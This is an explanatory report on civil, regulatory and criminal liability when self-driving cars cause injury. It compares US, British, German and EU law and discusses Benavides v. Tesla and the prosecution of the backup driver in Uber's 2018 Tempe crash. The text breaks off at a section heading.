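# Civil fines or prison for safety failures in self-driving cars and other automated machinery

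## What sanctions are there, and whom can they reach?

An automated vehicle can drive itself in at least some conditions. When one injures someone, the authorities can make a company pay, withdraw its permission to run the vehicles, or prosecute individuals, who may go to prison. Lawmakers face the same choice over aircraft autopilots, medical devices and factory machines. Much of the disagreement is about whether threatening an engineer or an executive with prison makes the machinery safer than penalties on the firm alone would.

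In an invented example, a driverless taxi reaches a lane half closed by roadworks on a wet evening. The software cannot determine whether the car may pass the cones, so it sends a query to a remote assistant, an employee who can see the car's camera images. The assistant answers yes. The car moves off, fails to detect a man stepping out from behind an excavator, and kills him. Eight months earlier, an engineer had warned a senior manager in writing that the software lost track of pedestrians partly hidden by construction equipment. She proposed keeping the fleet away from roadworks until her team had fixed the fault. The manager had a launch date to meet and set the warning aside.

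Many people and firms are connected to that car. A passenger sat in the back. A leasing company owns the vehicle. The operator, meaning the firm that runs the taxis in service, sent it down that street. The manufacturer, meaning the firm that designed the driving system and is responsible for its design, wrote the software. (One company may fill both roles.) A supplier made the cameras, and an insurer agreed to cover part of what the operator might owe. There are also the remote assistant, the engineer and the manager. Their legal exposure differs greatly. The insurer did nothing wrong and pays only because it signed a contract. The passenger touched no controls. The engineer did roughly what an engineer should do, though a prosecutor might ask why she kept approving releases after her warning led to no action.

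### Who was driving?

Traffic law usually starts with the driver, but a car that drives itself may not have one. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering standards body SAE International, sets out the six levels commonly used to describe driving automation. At level 0 the car may warn the driver or brake in an emergency, but it does no sustained driving. A level 1 feature handles either steering or speed, and a level 2 feature handles both at once. Both levels are driver assistance, so a human remains the driver and must keep watching the road. From level 3 upwards an automated driving system does the whole driving task. At level 3 it does so only in set conditions, such as a traffic jam, and a person must take over when prompted. At level 4 it is still limited to set conditions but needs no one to take over, and at level 5 it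 can drive everywhere.

Liability depends on whether the feature in use is driver assistance (level 2 or below) or an automated driving system (level 3 or above). According to a chart from SAE (2022), people using driver assistance are driving even with their feet off the pedals, while people using an automated driving system are not driving, even in the driver's seat. The chart gives a local driverless taxi as its example of level 4. A person's role depends on the system's design, whatever the person does, so someone who stops monitoring the road while adaptive cruise control is on is still the driver, though a neglectful one. The level applies to the feature in use at that moment, so the same car can be at level 2 on one street and level 4 on the next.

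If the taxi had been a private car with level 2 driver assistance, the police would begin with the person behind the wheel. At level 3 that person may look away but must respond to a takeover request, so for some seconds it is hard to say who was driving. British law uses the term "user-in-charge" for a person who is in a position to control a vehicle that is driving itself but is not controlling it. The taxi had no user-in-charge, so attention moves to the firms. California's new rules are a small example of this shift. Since July 2026, police there have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law, and the manufacturer has 72 hours to respond, according to the law blog Inside Global Tech.

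Product names are a poor guide to a system's level of automation. *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet*, a review of research up to 2024 by Dong, Cappuccio and colleagues, found that most systems then advertised as "autonomous" had level 2 or level 3 features. A better rule of thumb, from the plain-language explanation of the SAE standard in *Driving Automation Definitions*, is that anyone expected to pay attention is still driving.

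The remote assistant is harder to classify. SAE distinguishes "remote driving", in which a human outside the vehicle does the driving, from automated driving, as Open Road Law Blog's *SAE updates J3016 standard for automated driving systems with more clarity* (2021) explained. The robotaxi company Waymo does not count its own assistants as remote drivers. Its *Advice, not control* (2026) describes assistants who answer requests from the car and whose advice the driving system can reject, with about 70 of them on duty for 3,000 vehicles. The safety researcher Philip Koopman replies in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (2026) that every robotaxi has remote drivers in all but name and that the industry is putting off the question of who is responsible for them. An incident in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 investigation by the office of US Senator Edward J. Markey, gives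 his view some support. A Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on wrong information from an assistant. If a court saw the assistant in the invented crash as a driver rather than an adviser, she would be far more exposed to sanctions.

Pedestrians and passengers cannot judge for themselves whether a driving system is safe. Even when Senator Markey's office asked seven companies how often remote staff step in, all seven refused to disclose it. People also stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. After a thousand uneventful trips, watching feels like wasted effort, so no one is looking when a trip goes wrong. For both reasons, people have to rely on trust, as they do with lifts and autopilots. Since users' own caution gives little protection, someone else has to check the machinery, and legal sanctions are one way to make sure that happens.

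### Five consequences

Five things can follow from the crash. They differ in purpose, in the proof they need and in who bears the cost.

| Consequence | Main purpose | Usual standard of proof | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damages | Compensate the victim or the family | More likely than not | The losing defendant, often through an insurer |
| Civil penalty | Enforce a rule | Usually more likely than not | Usually the firm, which pays the state |
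| Loss of a permit | Keep a danger off the road | A regulator's finding under the permit rules | The operator or manufacturer, in lost business |
| Corporate criminal fine | Punish the firm | Beyond reasonable doubt, unless the firm admits guilt or strikes a deal | The firm, which pays the state |
| Personal criminal penalty | Punish an individual | Beyond reasonable doubt, unless the person admits guilt | The named person, in money or liberty |

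Some regulators can restrict a permit instead of revoking it. Under rules California adopted in April 2026, its Department of Motor Vehicles can limit a fleet's size, locations or speed, or the weather it drives in, when public safety requires it, as Transport Topics reported in *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. After the invented crash, a regulator with that power could bar the taxis from streets with roadworks, the restriction the engineer had proposed.

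The standards of proof reflect a choice about who should bear the risk of a wrong verdict. In *Addington v. Texas*, Chief Justice Burger of the US Supreme Court (1979) explained that the two sides in an ordinary dispute over money share that risk about equally, because society cares little which of them wins. In a criminal trial, society takes on almost all of the risk and accepts that some guilty people will go free. Some courts use an intermediate standard, "clear and convincing" evidence, for civil claims of fraud, where a defendant's reputation is at stake. Burger conceded that no one had directly studied how well jurors understand the differences between these standards. Still, the choice of standard can decide a case. Suppose the only sign that the manager read the warning is a log showing that he had it open for eleven seconds. A civil jury might well conclude that he probably read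 it, but a criminal jury that had to be sure he did should acquit.

People use the word "fine" for both civil and criminal sanctions, which blurs the difference between them. A Louisiana car dealership that failed to report large cash payments to the tax authorities received both kinds. It paid a $5,000 criminal fine under a plea agreement that ruled out further prosecution, and about a year later the government imposed a $27,000 civil penalty for the same conduct. The dealership objected that this was a second punishment, but a federal appeals court held in *Bickham Lincoln-Mercury Incorporated v. United States of America* (Dennis, 1999) that the civil penalty was not a prosecution and that the government could collect both. The civil penalty was more than five times the criminal fine, so whether a sanction is called criminal is a poor guide to its size.

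One person can also face both civil and criminal sanctions for the same conduct. In *Hudson v. United States* (1997), summarised in Annenberg Classroom's *Civil Penalty Does Not Bar Criminal Prosecution Based On Same Acts*, the Supreme Court let prosecutors pursue charges against bank officers over loans for which the officers had already paid civil fines and lost the right to work in banking.

*Corporate Criminal Liability*, a 2013 overview of US federal law by the Congressional Research Service, states that "Corporations cannot be jailed." A court can instead fine a company, place it on probation or order it to repay its victims. Few companies stand trial. Most plead guilty or enter a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors file a charge and later drop it if the company pays and reforms.

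A company has no mind of its own, so courts attribute its employees' knowledge and intent to it. Under federal law, a firm is guilty of a crime that an employee commits within the scope of the job and at least partly for the firm's benefit, even if the firm had forbidden it. The Congressional Research Service reports that it is unsettled whether a court may convict a company by combining what different employees knew. For example, an engineer might know about a defect but not the vehicles' routes, while a dispatcher knows that the routes run through roadworks but not about the defect. Neither employee would be guilty merely because of what the other knew.

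### States of mind

Most crimes require a guilty state of mind, and which one the law requires will often decide whether the manager risks conviction. Many American definitions of these states of mind follow the *Model Penal Code*, a template that the UMKC School of Law reproduces. Many legislatures have adopted the code in whole or in part, according to Open Casebook's *The Model Penal Code's Answer*.

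Intent, which the Code calls purpose, means that the person consciously aimed to cause the result. Nobody at the taxi company wanted a pedestrian to die, and intent to kill will hardly ever be the issue in a safety case.

Knowledge of a result means awareness that it is practically certain to follow. The manager had no such certainty about this man on this evening. The question is harder for large fleets. Waymo's cars cover more than four million miles a week, so a manager who leaves a serious defect in place might be nearly sure that it will eventually kill someone, without knowing whom. The Code's wording leaves unclear whether that counts as knowledge. Knowledge is easier to show when the crime depends on a fact, such as the existence of a defect, because awareness of a high probability that the fact exists is enough unless the person actually believed it did not.

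Recklessness fits the manager best. It means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in a way that departs grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave. The engineer's message would be the prosecution's best evidence, since it could show that the manager knew of the risk. He might still argue that he thought she was exaggerating, or that the risk was justified because the taxis crashed less often than human drivers.

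If the manager never opened the message, he disregarded nothing consciously, and the case becomes one of negligence, the failure to take the care that a reasonable person in his position would take. Ordinary negligence can be enough for damages. Criminal law usually requires more, and the Code's definition of negligence requires a gross departure from reasonable care. In England and Wales the crime is gross negligence manslaughter. *Gross Negligence Manslaughter*, guidance from the Crown Prosecution Service, requires a breach of a duty of care that causes a death, a serious and obvious risk of death that a reasonably prudent person in that role would have foreseen, and conduct that was "truly exceptionally bad". A risk of serious injury is not enough. Neither is a risk that only further investigation would have revealed, because courts judge foreseeability by what was known at the time of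 the breach. That could help the manager, although the same case law leaves room to convict people who fail to act despite clear warnings. The remote assistant who gave one hasty answer is probably safe from this charge, because English judges tell juries that even very serious mistakes fall well short of manslaughter.

Strict liability needs no proof of fault. It applies mainly in product liability, a maker's duty to compensate people injured by a defective product. If the software was defective, the manufacturer may owe the family money however carefully it tested. Criminal law uses strict liability sparingly, mostly for minor violations and for offences where the legislature clearly meant not to require fault. In the United States, the similar responsible corporate officer doctrine lets a court convict a manager who had the power to prevent certain public-health violations, without proof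 that the manager knew of them. If a similar rule covered driverless taxis, the engineer's message would hardly matter. Prosecutors would need to show that the manager had the authority to keep the fleet away from roadworks and failed to use it.

### Deterrence

Damages compensate for a past loss. The case for punishment rests partly on deterrence, which means preventing breaches by threatening punishment. The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016) describes deterrence as a theory of choice in which people weigh the benefits of a crime against its drawbacks. For the manager, the benefit was launching on schedule.

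The punishment he faces can be measured by its certainty, severity and speed. Certainty is the chance that he is punished at all. Here, someone has to get hurt, an investigator has to find the message, and a prosecutor has to persuade a court. Severity is how much the punishment hurts, in money or in months of prison. Economists multiply certainty by severity to get an expected punishment. Speed, which criminologists call celerity, is the time between the breach and the penalty. In the invented case, eight months passed before anyone was hurt, and an investigation and trial could add years.

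Simply Psychology's *Deterrence Theory (Criminology)* distinguishes general deterrence, which works on everyone who sees an offender punished, from specific deterrence, which is meant to stop that offender from doing it again. If the manager went to prison, general deterrence would be the effect on executives at other robotaxi firms who have also received warnings. Specific deterrence would matter only if he ran a fleet again. Prison also incapacitates, because he could not launch anything while inside, even if the sentence had not changed his mind. Suspending a permit similarly keeps a fleet off the road, even when threats would not deter the firm.

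## Who pays when an automated vehicle injures someone?

When a defect in a self-driving car injures a pedestrian, the manufacturer may ultimately have to pay under American, British and German law. The three systems differ on who pays the pedestrian first, and on who bears the loss if nobody can prove what went wrong in the software. In the United States, she usually has to prove her case or settle it before anyone pays. In Great Britain and Germany, an insurer pays her first and can then claim against the manufacturer. The European Union's new product liability rules, which cover products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, make claims against software makers easier to prove.

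### The United States

No federal scheme compensates people hurt by automated vehicles. They sue under state law, usually for negligence, product liability or both. A negligence claim alleges careless conduct, such as a driver looking away or an operator sending its taxis into roadworks after an engineer had warned against it. Product liability is strict in most states, so the plaintiff has to prove only that the product had a defect and that the defect caused the injury.

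Software that works exactly as its developers intended can still have a design defect. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the two tests that Florida courts use. Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when it is used as intended or in a way the manufacturer could foresee. Under the risk-utility test, the plaintiff must identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the risk, and show that the product was not reasonably safe without it. In the invented taxi crash, the engineer's proposal to keep the fleet away from roadworks is an obvious candidate for that alternative design. Plaintiffs need expert witnesses to prove a design defect, which makes these cases expensive.

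A manufacturer can also be liable for failing to warn of a danger. The manual for a driver-assistance system nearly always contains a warning, so plaintiffs usually argue that the product's name, advertising and everyday behaviour led drivers to disregard it.

Several people may share the blame, and most states then divide it by percentage, a method called comparative fault. Some states let the plaintiff collect the whole sum from one defendant, who must then seek the other defendants' shares from them. In Florida each defendant generally pays only its own share, so the plaintiff may not recover the full sum if one of the people at fault is a private motorist with little insurance.

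Punitive damages are added to compensation to punish the defendant. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group, says in a brief supporting Tesla that Florida requires clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct, or of gross negligence on a par with criminal manslaughter. A punitive award therefore resembles a criminal fine, except that the plaintiff receives the money and the company gets no criminal record.

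### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S near Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot is level 2 driver assistance, so McGee was still the driver. The system limited the car to 45 miles per hour on that road, but he was pressing the accelerator and going 62. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

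The order from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida includes facts unfavorable to both sides. The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it neither sounded an alert nor applied the emergency brakes. Tesla's manual restricted the steering feature to highways and limited-access roads, but the software let McGee switch it on elsewhere. In three months of ownership, he had been locked out of Autopilot 23 times for inattention. He often regained access by pulling over, shifting into park and driving off again. Tesla recorded all this and did not significantly restrict his use.

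About a minute before the crash, a dashboard alert warned the driver that the cruise control would not brake while he overrode it. He told the emergency operator that he had not been looking. He later accepted that spotting stop signs was his job, but he also testified that he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle.

The plaintiffs' experts said Autopilot lacked a limit on where it would engage, a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. They pointed out that General Motors already confined its Super Cruise system to the roads it was designed for, and that federal crash investigators had recommended such limits in 2017.

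Tesla (2025) argued in its post-trial motion that McGee alone caused the crash. It said that no car on sale in 2019 would have stopped while the driver was pressing the accelerator, that no car had all the features the experts wanted, and that McGee had ignored clear warnings. The company also complained that the plaintiffs' lawyers had inflamed the jury with statements by its chief executive, Elon Musk, about what future cars would do.

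Tesla's argument is strong on braking but weaker on the geographical limit, because a rival had already built one. Causation is the hardest part of the case. One of the plaintiffs' own experts, the robotics professor Missy Cummings, conceded that it was speculative whether McGee would have left the phone on the floor if Autopilot had refused to engage on that road, and people ran that stop sign without Autopilot too. But Florida law requires only that a defect was, more likely than not, a substantial factor in the injury, even if it was not the main cause. The judge considered McGee's misplaced confidence in the car enough evidence to put that question to a jury.

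In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It valued the losses at $129 million, of which $59 million was for Benavides Leon's parents, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett, and $70 million was for Angulo. Tesla's share was about $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs, so the settlement was all they could collect from him for his share of about $86 million.

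Judge Beth Bloom upheld the award of roughly $243 million against Tesla in February 2026, finding that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict, as Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reported. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which backs Tesla, still listed the appeal as pending in August, and no ruling has been reported since.

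Much of the appeal concerns the $200 million in punitive damages. In *Tesla v. Banner*, a 2025 decision about another Autopilot death, a Florida appeals court refused to allow punitive damages, and Tesla maintains that a federal court applying Florida law must follow that decision. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court hearing the appeal to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive award to three times Tesla's share of the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

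| Possible outcome of the appeal | Compensation from Tesla | Punitive damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict stands | $42.6 million | $200 million | $242.6 million |
| Punitive award falls to three times Tesla's share | $42.6 million | $127.7 million | $170.3 million |
| Punitive award falls to the same amount as Tesla's share | $42.6 million | $42.6 million | $85.1 million |
| Tesla also wins its requested cut in compensation | $23 million | $23 million | $46 million |
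| No punitive damages | $42.6 million | None | $42.6 million |
| Tesla wins on liability | None | None | None |

Electrek reported that Tesla turned down an offer to settle for $60 million before the trial. Tesla would end up paying less than that only under one of the last three outcomes, even before counting legal costs.

### Great Britain

The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 separates paying the victim from deciding whose fault the crash was. Under section 2, if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer is liable for the resulting death, injury or property damage, with some limits on property claims. The injured person has to show that the vehicle was driving itself and caused the accident, but does not have to identify a fault in its software. The person in the driving seat can also claim, whereas compulsory motor insurance does not cover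 the injuries of a driver who causes an ordinary crash.

The insurer pays less if the injured person's own carelessness contributed to the accident. It owes nothing to the person in charge of the vehicle if the accident was wholly due to their negligence in letting the vehicle drive itself when that was not appropriate. A policy can also exclude or limit cover for an insured person who tampered with the software or failed to install an update they knew, or should have known, was safety-critical. The insurer still pays an injured pedestrian in that case, but may be able to recover the money from the policyholder.

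Section 5 then lets the insurer claim from anyone who would have been liable to the victim, such as the manufacturer. To do so, the insurer, rather than the victim, must prove either negligence or liability under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, Britain's strict product liability law. That Act predates wireless software updates, and lawyers disagree about whether software on its own is a "product" under it.

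British courts have had almost no chance to apply this model. It covers only vehicles that the government has officially recognised as able to drive themselves safely, and the government aims to bring in the full authorisation scheme under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 in the second half of 2027.

### Germany

German law reached a similar result long before vehicles had software. Under section 7 of the Road Traffic Act, the keeper of a vehicle is liable when its operation kills or injures someone, even if the keeper did nothing wrong. The keeper is the person or firm that runs the vehicle on its own account and controls its use, and may not be the legal owner. A family that leases a car is normally its keeper, and a robotaxi operator would normally be the keeper of its fleet. Force majeure is one of the few defences, and a software fault does not qualify.

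This liability is the same whether a human or a computer was driving, so the victim does not have to prove who was in control during a level 3 handover. Keepers must carry insurance, and the victim can claim directly from the insurer. In return for not requiring proof of fault, the Act caps what the keeper owes for deaths and injuries in one accident at €5 million, or €10 million if an automated driving system caused the harm. To recover more, a victim has to prove fault or a product defect.

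After paying, the insurer can seek a contribution from the manufacturer. The Act requires cars with automated driving systems to record when control passes between the person and the system. The insurer can use this record to establish which of them was driving, but not why the system failed to brake.

Japan has a similar rule. Under its Automobile Liability Security Act, whoever runs a vehicle for their own benefit must compensate an injured person unless they can prove that they and the driver took due care, that the victim or a third party was at fault, and that the vehicle had no defect. The owner of a self-driving car would find it hard to prove that the vehicle had no defect.

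### The new EU directive

In Germany, keeper liability determines who pays the victim, and product liability determines whether the manufacturer ultimately pays. Directive 2024/2853 replaces the European product liability rules from 1985, which left it unclear whether software was a product. Article 4 of the new directive expressly includes software, so a company that supplies only the driving system can be liable alongside the carmaker. The manufacturer also remains responsible after the sale for defects caused by its own updates or by its failure to supply an update needed for safety.

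The changes to the rules of proof may matter more. The injured person still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. Once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The court presumes that the product was defective if the company does not comply, if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, or if it failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, she only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely for the court to presume it. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

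The presumptions help most in cases that are already fairly strong. If the taxi's driving system had lost sight of a pedestrian in plain view, a German claimant might call that an obvious malfunction and leave the company to explain it. But the man in the invented crash came out from behind an excavator, so the company would reply that any driver might have missed him.

Article 2 applies the directive to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Cars already on the road stay under the old rules, so for years two owners of the same model could have different rights. A large enough software update might count as a new product, and lawyers will no doubt dispute how large it has to be. Member states must also write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. In December 2025, the German government approved a bill to do so. If a country is late, people injured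 there cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company, because a directive binds states rather than private companies.

### One injury under three systems

Suppose a private car is driving itself lawfully at level 4 and hits a pedestrian, whose losses come to 1 million in the local currency. A court would put 10% of the blame on her because she stepped out without looking. The rest is due to a defect in the driving system, and the car's owner did nothing wrong.

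In the United States she has no good claim against the owner, so she sues the manufacturer. Her health insurer may cover the hospital bills, but will usually seek repayment from any award. If her experts fail to persuade the jury, she gets nothing. If she proves the defect, the manufacturer owes her 900,000, of which her lawyer might take a third, leaving her 600,000.

In Britain the car's insurer pays the injured woman 900,000 and then decides whether to claim against the manufacturer. In Germany the keeper is liable for 900,000, well below the cap, and the keeper's insurer pays it. That insurer can then try to shift all or most of the cost to the manufacturer.

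| | Who pays her first | Final cost if someone proves the defect | Final cost if nobody does |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Nobody, until a settlement or judgment | Manufacturer 900,000; pedestrian 100,000 plus legal fees | Pedestrian 1 million |
| Great Britain | The car's insurer | Manufacturer 900,000; pedestrian 100,000 | Insurer 900,000; pedestrian 100,000 |
| Germany | The keeper's insurer | Manufacturer up to 900,000; pedestrian 100,000 | Insurer 900,000; pedestrian 100,000 |

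Insurers pass their losses on in premiums, so when a defect exists but nobody can prove it (the last column), British and German motorists share the cost of the injury. The manufacturer pays no compensation in that case in any of the three countries.

The result changes if the car had only driver assistance and fault is divided as in *Benavides*, with the pedestrian bearing none. In Florida the manufacturer would owe 330,000 and the driver 670,000. The driver may be unable to pay, since many American states require only a few tens of thousands of dollars of insurance for each injured person. The British Act of 2018 would not apply, because the car was not driving itself. The driver's ordinary insurer would still have to pay the full million, and could then seek 330,000 from the manufacturer. The German insurer would be in much the same position.

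### Are damages enough to make manufacturers careful?

In theory, a company that has to pay for all the harm its product does will fix every defect that costs less to fix than to leave alone, even without the threat of fines or prison. Suppose a repair costs $10 million and would prevent two deaths, each causing losses of $8 million. A company that expects to pay the full $16 million will make the repair.

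If only half of the families win, and the jury puts a third of the blame on the company, as in *Benavides*, the expected bill drops to about $2.7 million, which is less than the repair costs. Punitive damages can raise the bill above that cost again. With them, Tesla's total in *Benavides* was 5.7 times its share of the compensation, and multiplying the expected bill by 5.7 gives about $15 million. If punitive damages are capped at three times compensation, the bill is just under $11 million, barely more than the repair costs. If they equal compensation, it is about $5 million, and the repair again costs more. The dispute before the Eleventh Circuit therefore affects much more than one payment. These calculations also overstate the effect of punitive damages, because they assume an award in every successful case. The Washington Legal Foundation, quoting *Banner*, says Florida courts have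 "all but eliminated" them in car-defect cases.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and three trade associations argue in *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) that verdicts like this one work as an "innovation tax". A carmaker that offers no driver assistance faces no claim that its assistance was inadequate, so it may leave out features that would save lives. Extra features can also cause crashes, since a car that brakes for objects outside its lane will sometimes brake for nothing and be hit from behind. The concern is reasonable when a jury demands technology that hardly exists. It is less convincing as an objection to the geographical limit, which would have restricted Autopilot to roads where Tesla's own manual allowed it.

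European awards are too small to raise that worry, but they make the first one more serious. German courts do not award punitive damages, and English courts do so only in narrow circumstances. Under the Fatal Accidents Act 1976, parents in England and Wales can claim a fixed sum for bereavement only if the child was under 18 and had never married. The parents of a 22-year-old would get nothing for bereavement, for which the Florida jury awarded $59 million.

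Damages can still cost an insured company money, because premiums rise with claims and large manufacturers carry much of the risk themselves. Florida and some other states also do not let a company insure against punitive damages for its own misconduct. These facts weaken the common argument that damages may not deter a company whose insurer pays them. Insurers can also be more effective opponents for a manufacturer than families are. A British insurer that has paid for thirty similar crashes can see a pattern and afford the engineers to prove it. But it may not pursue the manufacturer, since it can also recover the money by raising everyone's premiums.

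Arbitration clauses keep some claims away from juries. Tesla's sales contracts and Waymo's passenger terms send many disputes to a private arbitrator, whose proceedings are usually confidential. In 2023 a federal judge in California relied on such clauses to send several Tesla owners' claims about Autopilot's marketing to arbitration. The clauses bind only people who agreed to them, so bystanders such as Benavides Leon and Angulo, who were standing beside a parked car, are the hardest for a manufacturer to keep out of court. The new EU directive forbids contract terms that exclude or limit a manufacturer's liability to the injured person.

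Settlements are harder to assess because so little is known about them. In 2023 Johna Story, 71, got out of her car on an Arizona highway to direct traffic around a crash caused by sun glare. A Tesla Model Y using Full Self-Driving, which despite its name is a driver-assistance system, struck her at high speed and killed her. Her daughter sued Tesla and the driver, and the case settled on undisclosed terms, according to TTNews' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona* (June 2026). Because it settled, no jury decided whether the system was defective, and nobody outside the case knows how much Tesla paid, how much the driver paid, or what Tesla's internal documents would have shown about cameras in low sun.

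The Arizona settlement fits a pattern. A day before the trial was due to start, Tesla settled with the family of Walter Huang, an engineer who died in a 2018 crash (Associated Press, 2024). *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the company also settled a suit over a fatal collision with a parked fire truck. An undisclosed settlement can still deter the company that pays it, but it does much less to deter rival manufacturers, who never learn the amount. Too few cases reach a verdict to show what a carmaker typically pays for a death. Some of the facts still come out in other ways. Bloomberg reconstructed the Arizona crash partly from public records, and the federal safety regulator is still investigating the system despite the settlement.

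The last of the four problems, proof, seems the most serious. The best evidence about a driving system is on the manufacturer's computers. In *Benavides*, Tesla told the plaintiffs that certain data from the crash did not exist, but an outside expert retrieved them. Electrek reports that the judge sanctioned the company in October 2025 for "willful" and "deliberate" violations. In a motion filed two months earlier, Tesla said the court had so far found neither bad faith nor harm to the plaintiffs' case. In another Florida suit over a fatal crash, a family has accused Tesla of repeatedly refusing to hand over records of impact tests, according to Law360's *Tesla Faces Case-Ending Sanctions In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit*, but the allegation is so far unproven.

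Courts can impose sanctions, and they can also presume a defect, as the EU directive now requires in some cases. American law has presumptions too. *Product-Defect Presumption Lives On* (Rabb, 2026) reports that a Florida appeals court kept one in place when it upheld a $103 million award against Ford over a modified Mustang that exploded. But an exploding car is an easier case than a driving system that made a poor decision in the dark, and a presumption doesn't help a family that cannot find a lawyer to take the case.

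Full automation should increase the manufacturer's share of each loss, because there will be no driver to take part of the blame, as McGee took 67%. Damages should then deter manufacturers more. In a podcast interview that Tesla attached to its motion, Cummings said that drivers had served as the company's scapegoat, and that it will have no scapegoat once its cars really drive themselves.

The company would still normally pay the damages because it has the money, although an injured person can in principle sue an employee for the employee's own negligence. The manager who set the engineer's warning aside might lose a bonus or his job if he still worked there by the time of the verdict, which in *Benavides* came more than six years after the crash.

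## Who is prosecuted when an automated vehicle kills someone?

When an automated vehicle kills someone, prosecutors have so far mainly charged the person in the driver's seat, although a company or its insurer usually pays the damages. In three American cases, prosecutors charged a test driver working for Uber, a limousine driver using Tesla's Autopilot, and a delivery driver using Tesla's Full Self-Driving. No prosecutor is publicly known to have charged a self-driving company with homicide. Federal prosecutors charged the robotaxi company Cruise in 2024, but over a false report about a crash that the injured pedestrian survived.

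### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, where there was no crosswalk. A Volvo that Uber had fitted with its experimental driving system hit her at 39 miles per hour and killed her. Uber was testing a car meant to drive itself, but the prototype still needed a person to catch its mistakes, and Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel. Her position was much like that of someone using driver assistance, except that watching the road was her job.

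The fullest account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but does not assign legal fault. The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software then switched several times between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each switch discarded the record of her earlier positions, so the software could not predict that she was walking into the car's path. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing away from crosswalks.

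The system did not register an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber, worried about false alarms, had programmed a one-second pause before any emergency braking, and Vasquez got no alert during that second. When the pause ended, the system could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits. Uber had designed it to sound a warning and slow gradually in that situation, not to brake hard to reduce the force of the impact. Uber had also switched off Volvo's automatic emergency brakes while its own system was driving. By a rough calculation from the NTSB's figures, the car needed about 21 metres to stop with its brakes fully on, and Herzberg was about 22 metres away when the system registered the emergency. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so even if the car had braked fully at that point, it might still have hit her, but at low speed.

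The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The car was moving on public roads for about half an hour, and Vasquez spent 34% of that time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and up about one second before it. Prosecutors said she was streaming the television show *The Voice* on a phone. Her lawyers said the show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a messaging program on her work phone, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). The NTSB attributed her distraction to her personal phone.

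The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also found that Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and lack of measures against complacency had contributed. Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and the NTSB described long spells of looking away as "a typical effect of automation complacency". Fortune (2019) reported that the unit running the tests had no separate safety division and that Uber had gone from two people in each test car to one less than five months before the crash. A second person might have noticed that Vasquez kept looking down.

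The county prosecutor's office in Phoenix had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County. The attorney there, Sheila Polk, replied in a one-page letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. Polk (2019) gave no reasons, so it is unclear whether she thought the evidence was too weak or the law did not apply to the company. She wrote the letter in March 2019, eight months before the NTSB adopted its findings about Uber's safety culture. She returned the case to Phoenix and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat should have been able to see.

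In 2020, prosecutors in Phoenix charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. Street safety advocates objected that the case left out her employer and the people who had designed the car and the road, according to Streetsblog New York City's *Human Driver of 'Driverless' Car Charged in 2018 Ped Death* (2020). In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment. Her lawyer asked for six months of unsupervised probation, arguing that a crash was inevitable with only one employee in the car. The prosecutor replied that Vasquez "had one job and one job only". The judge gave her three years of supervised probation and ordered her to pay restitution. A court could reduce the felony to a misdemeanour if she completed probation. The county attorney, Rachel Mitchell, said that safety must be a driver's first priority "regardless of whatever technology might be available", according to Armstrong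 & Getty's *Backup Driver Of Self-Driving Uber Pleads Guilty In Pedestrian Death Case* (2023).

### Two Tesla drivers

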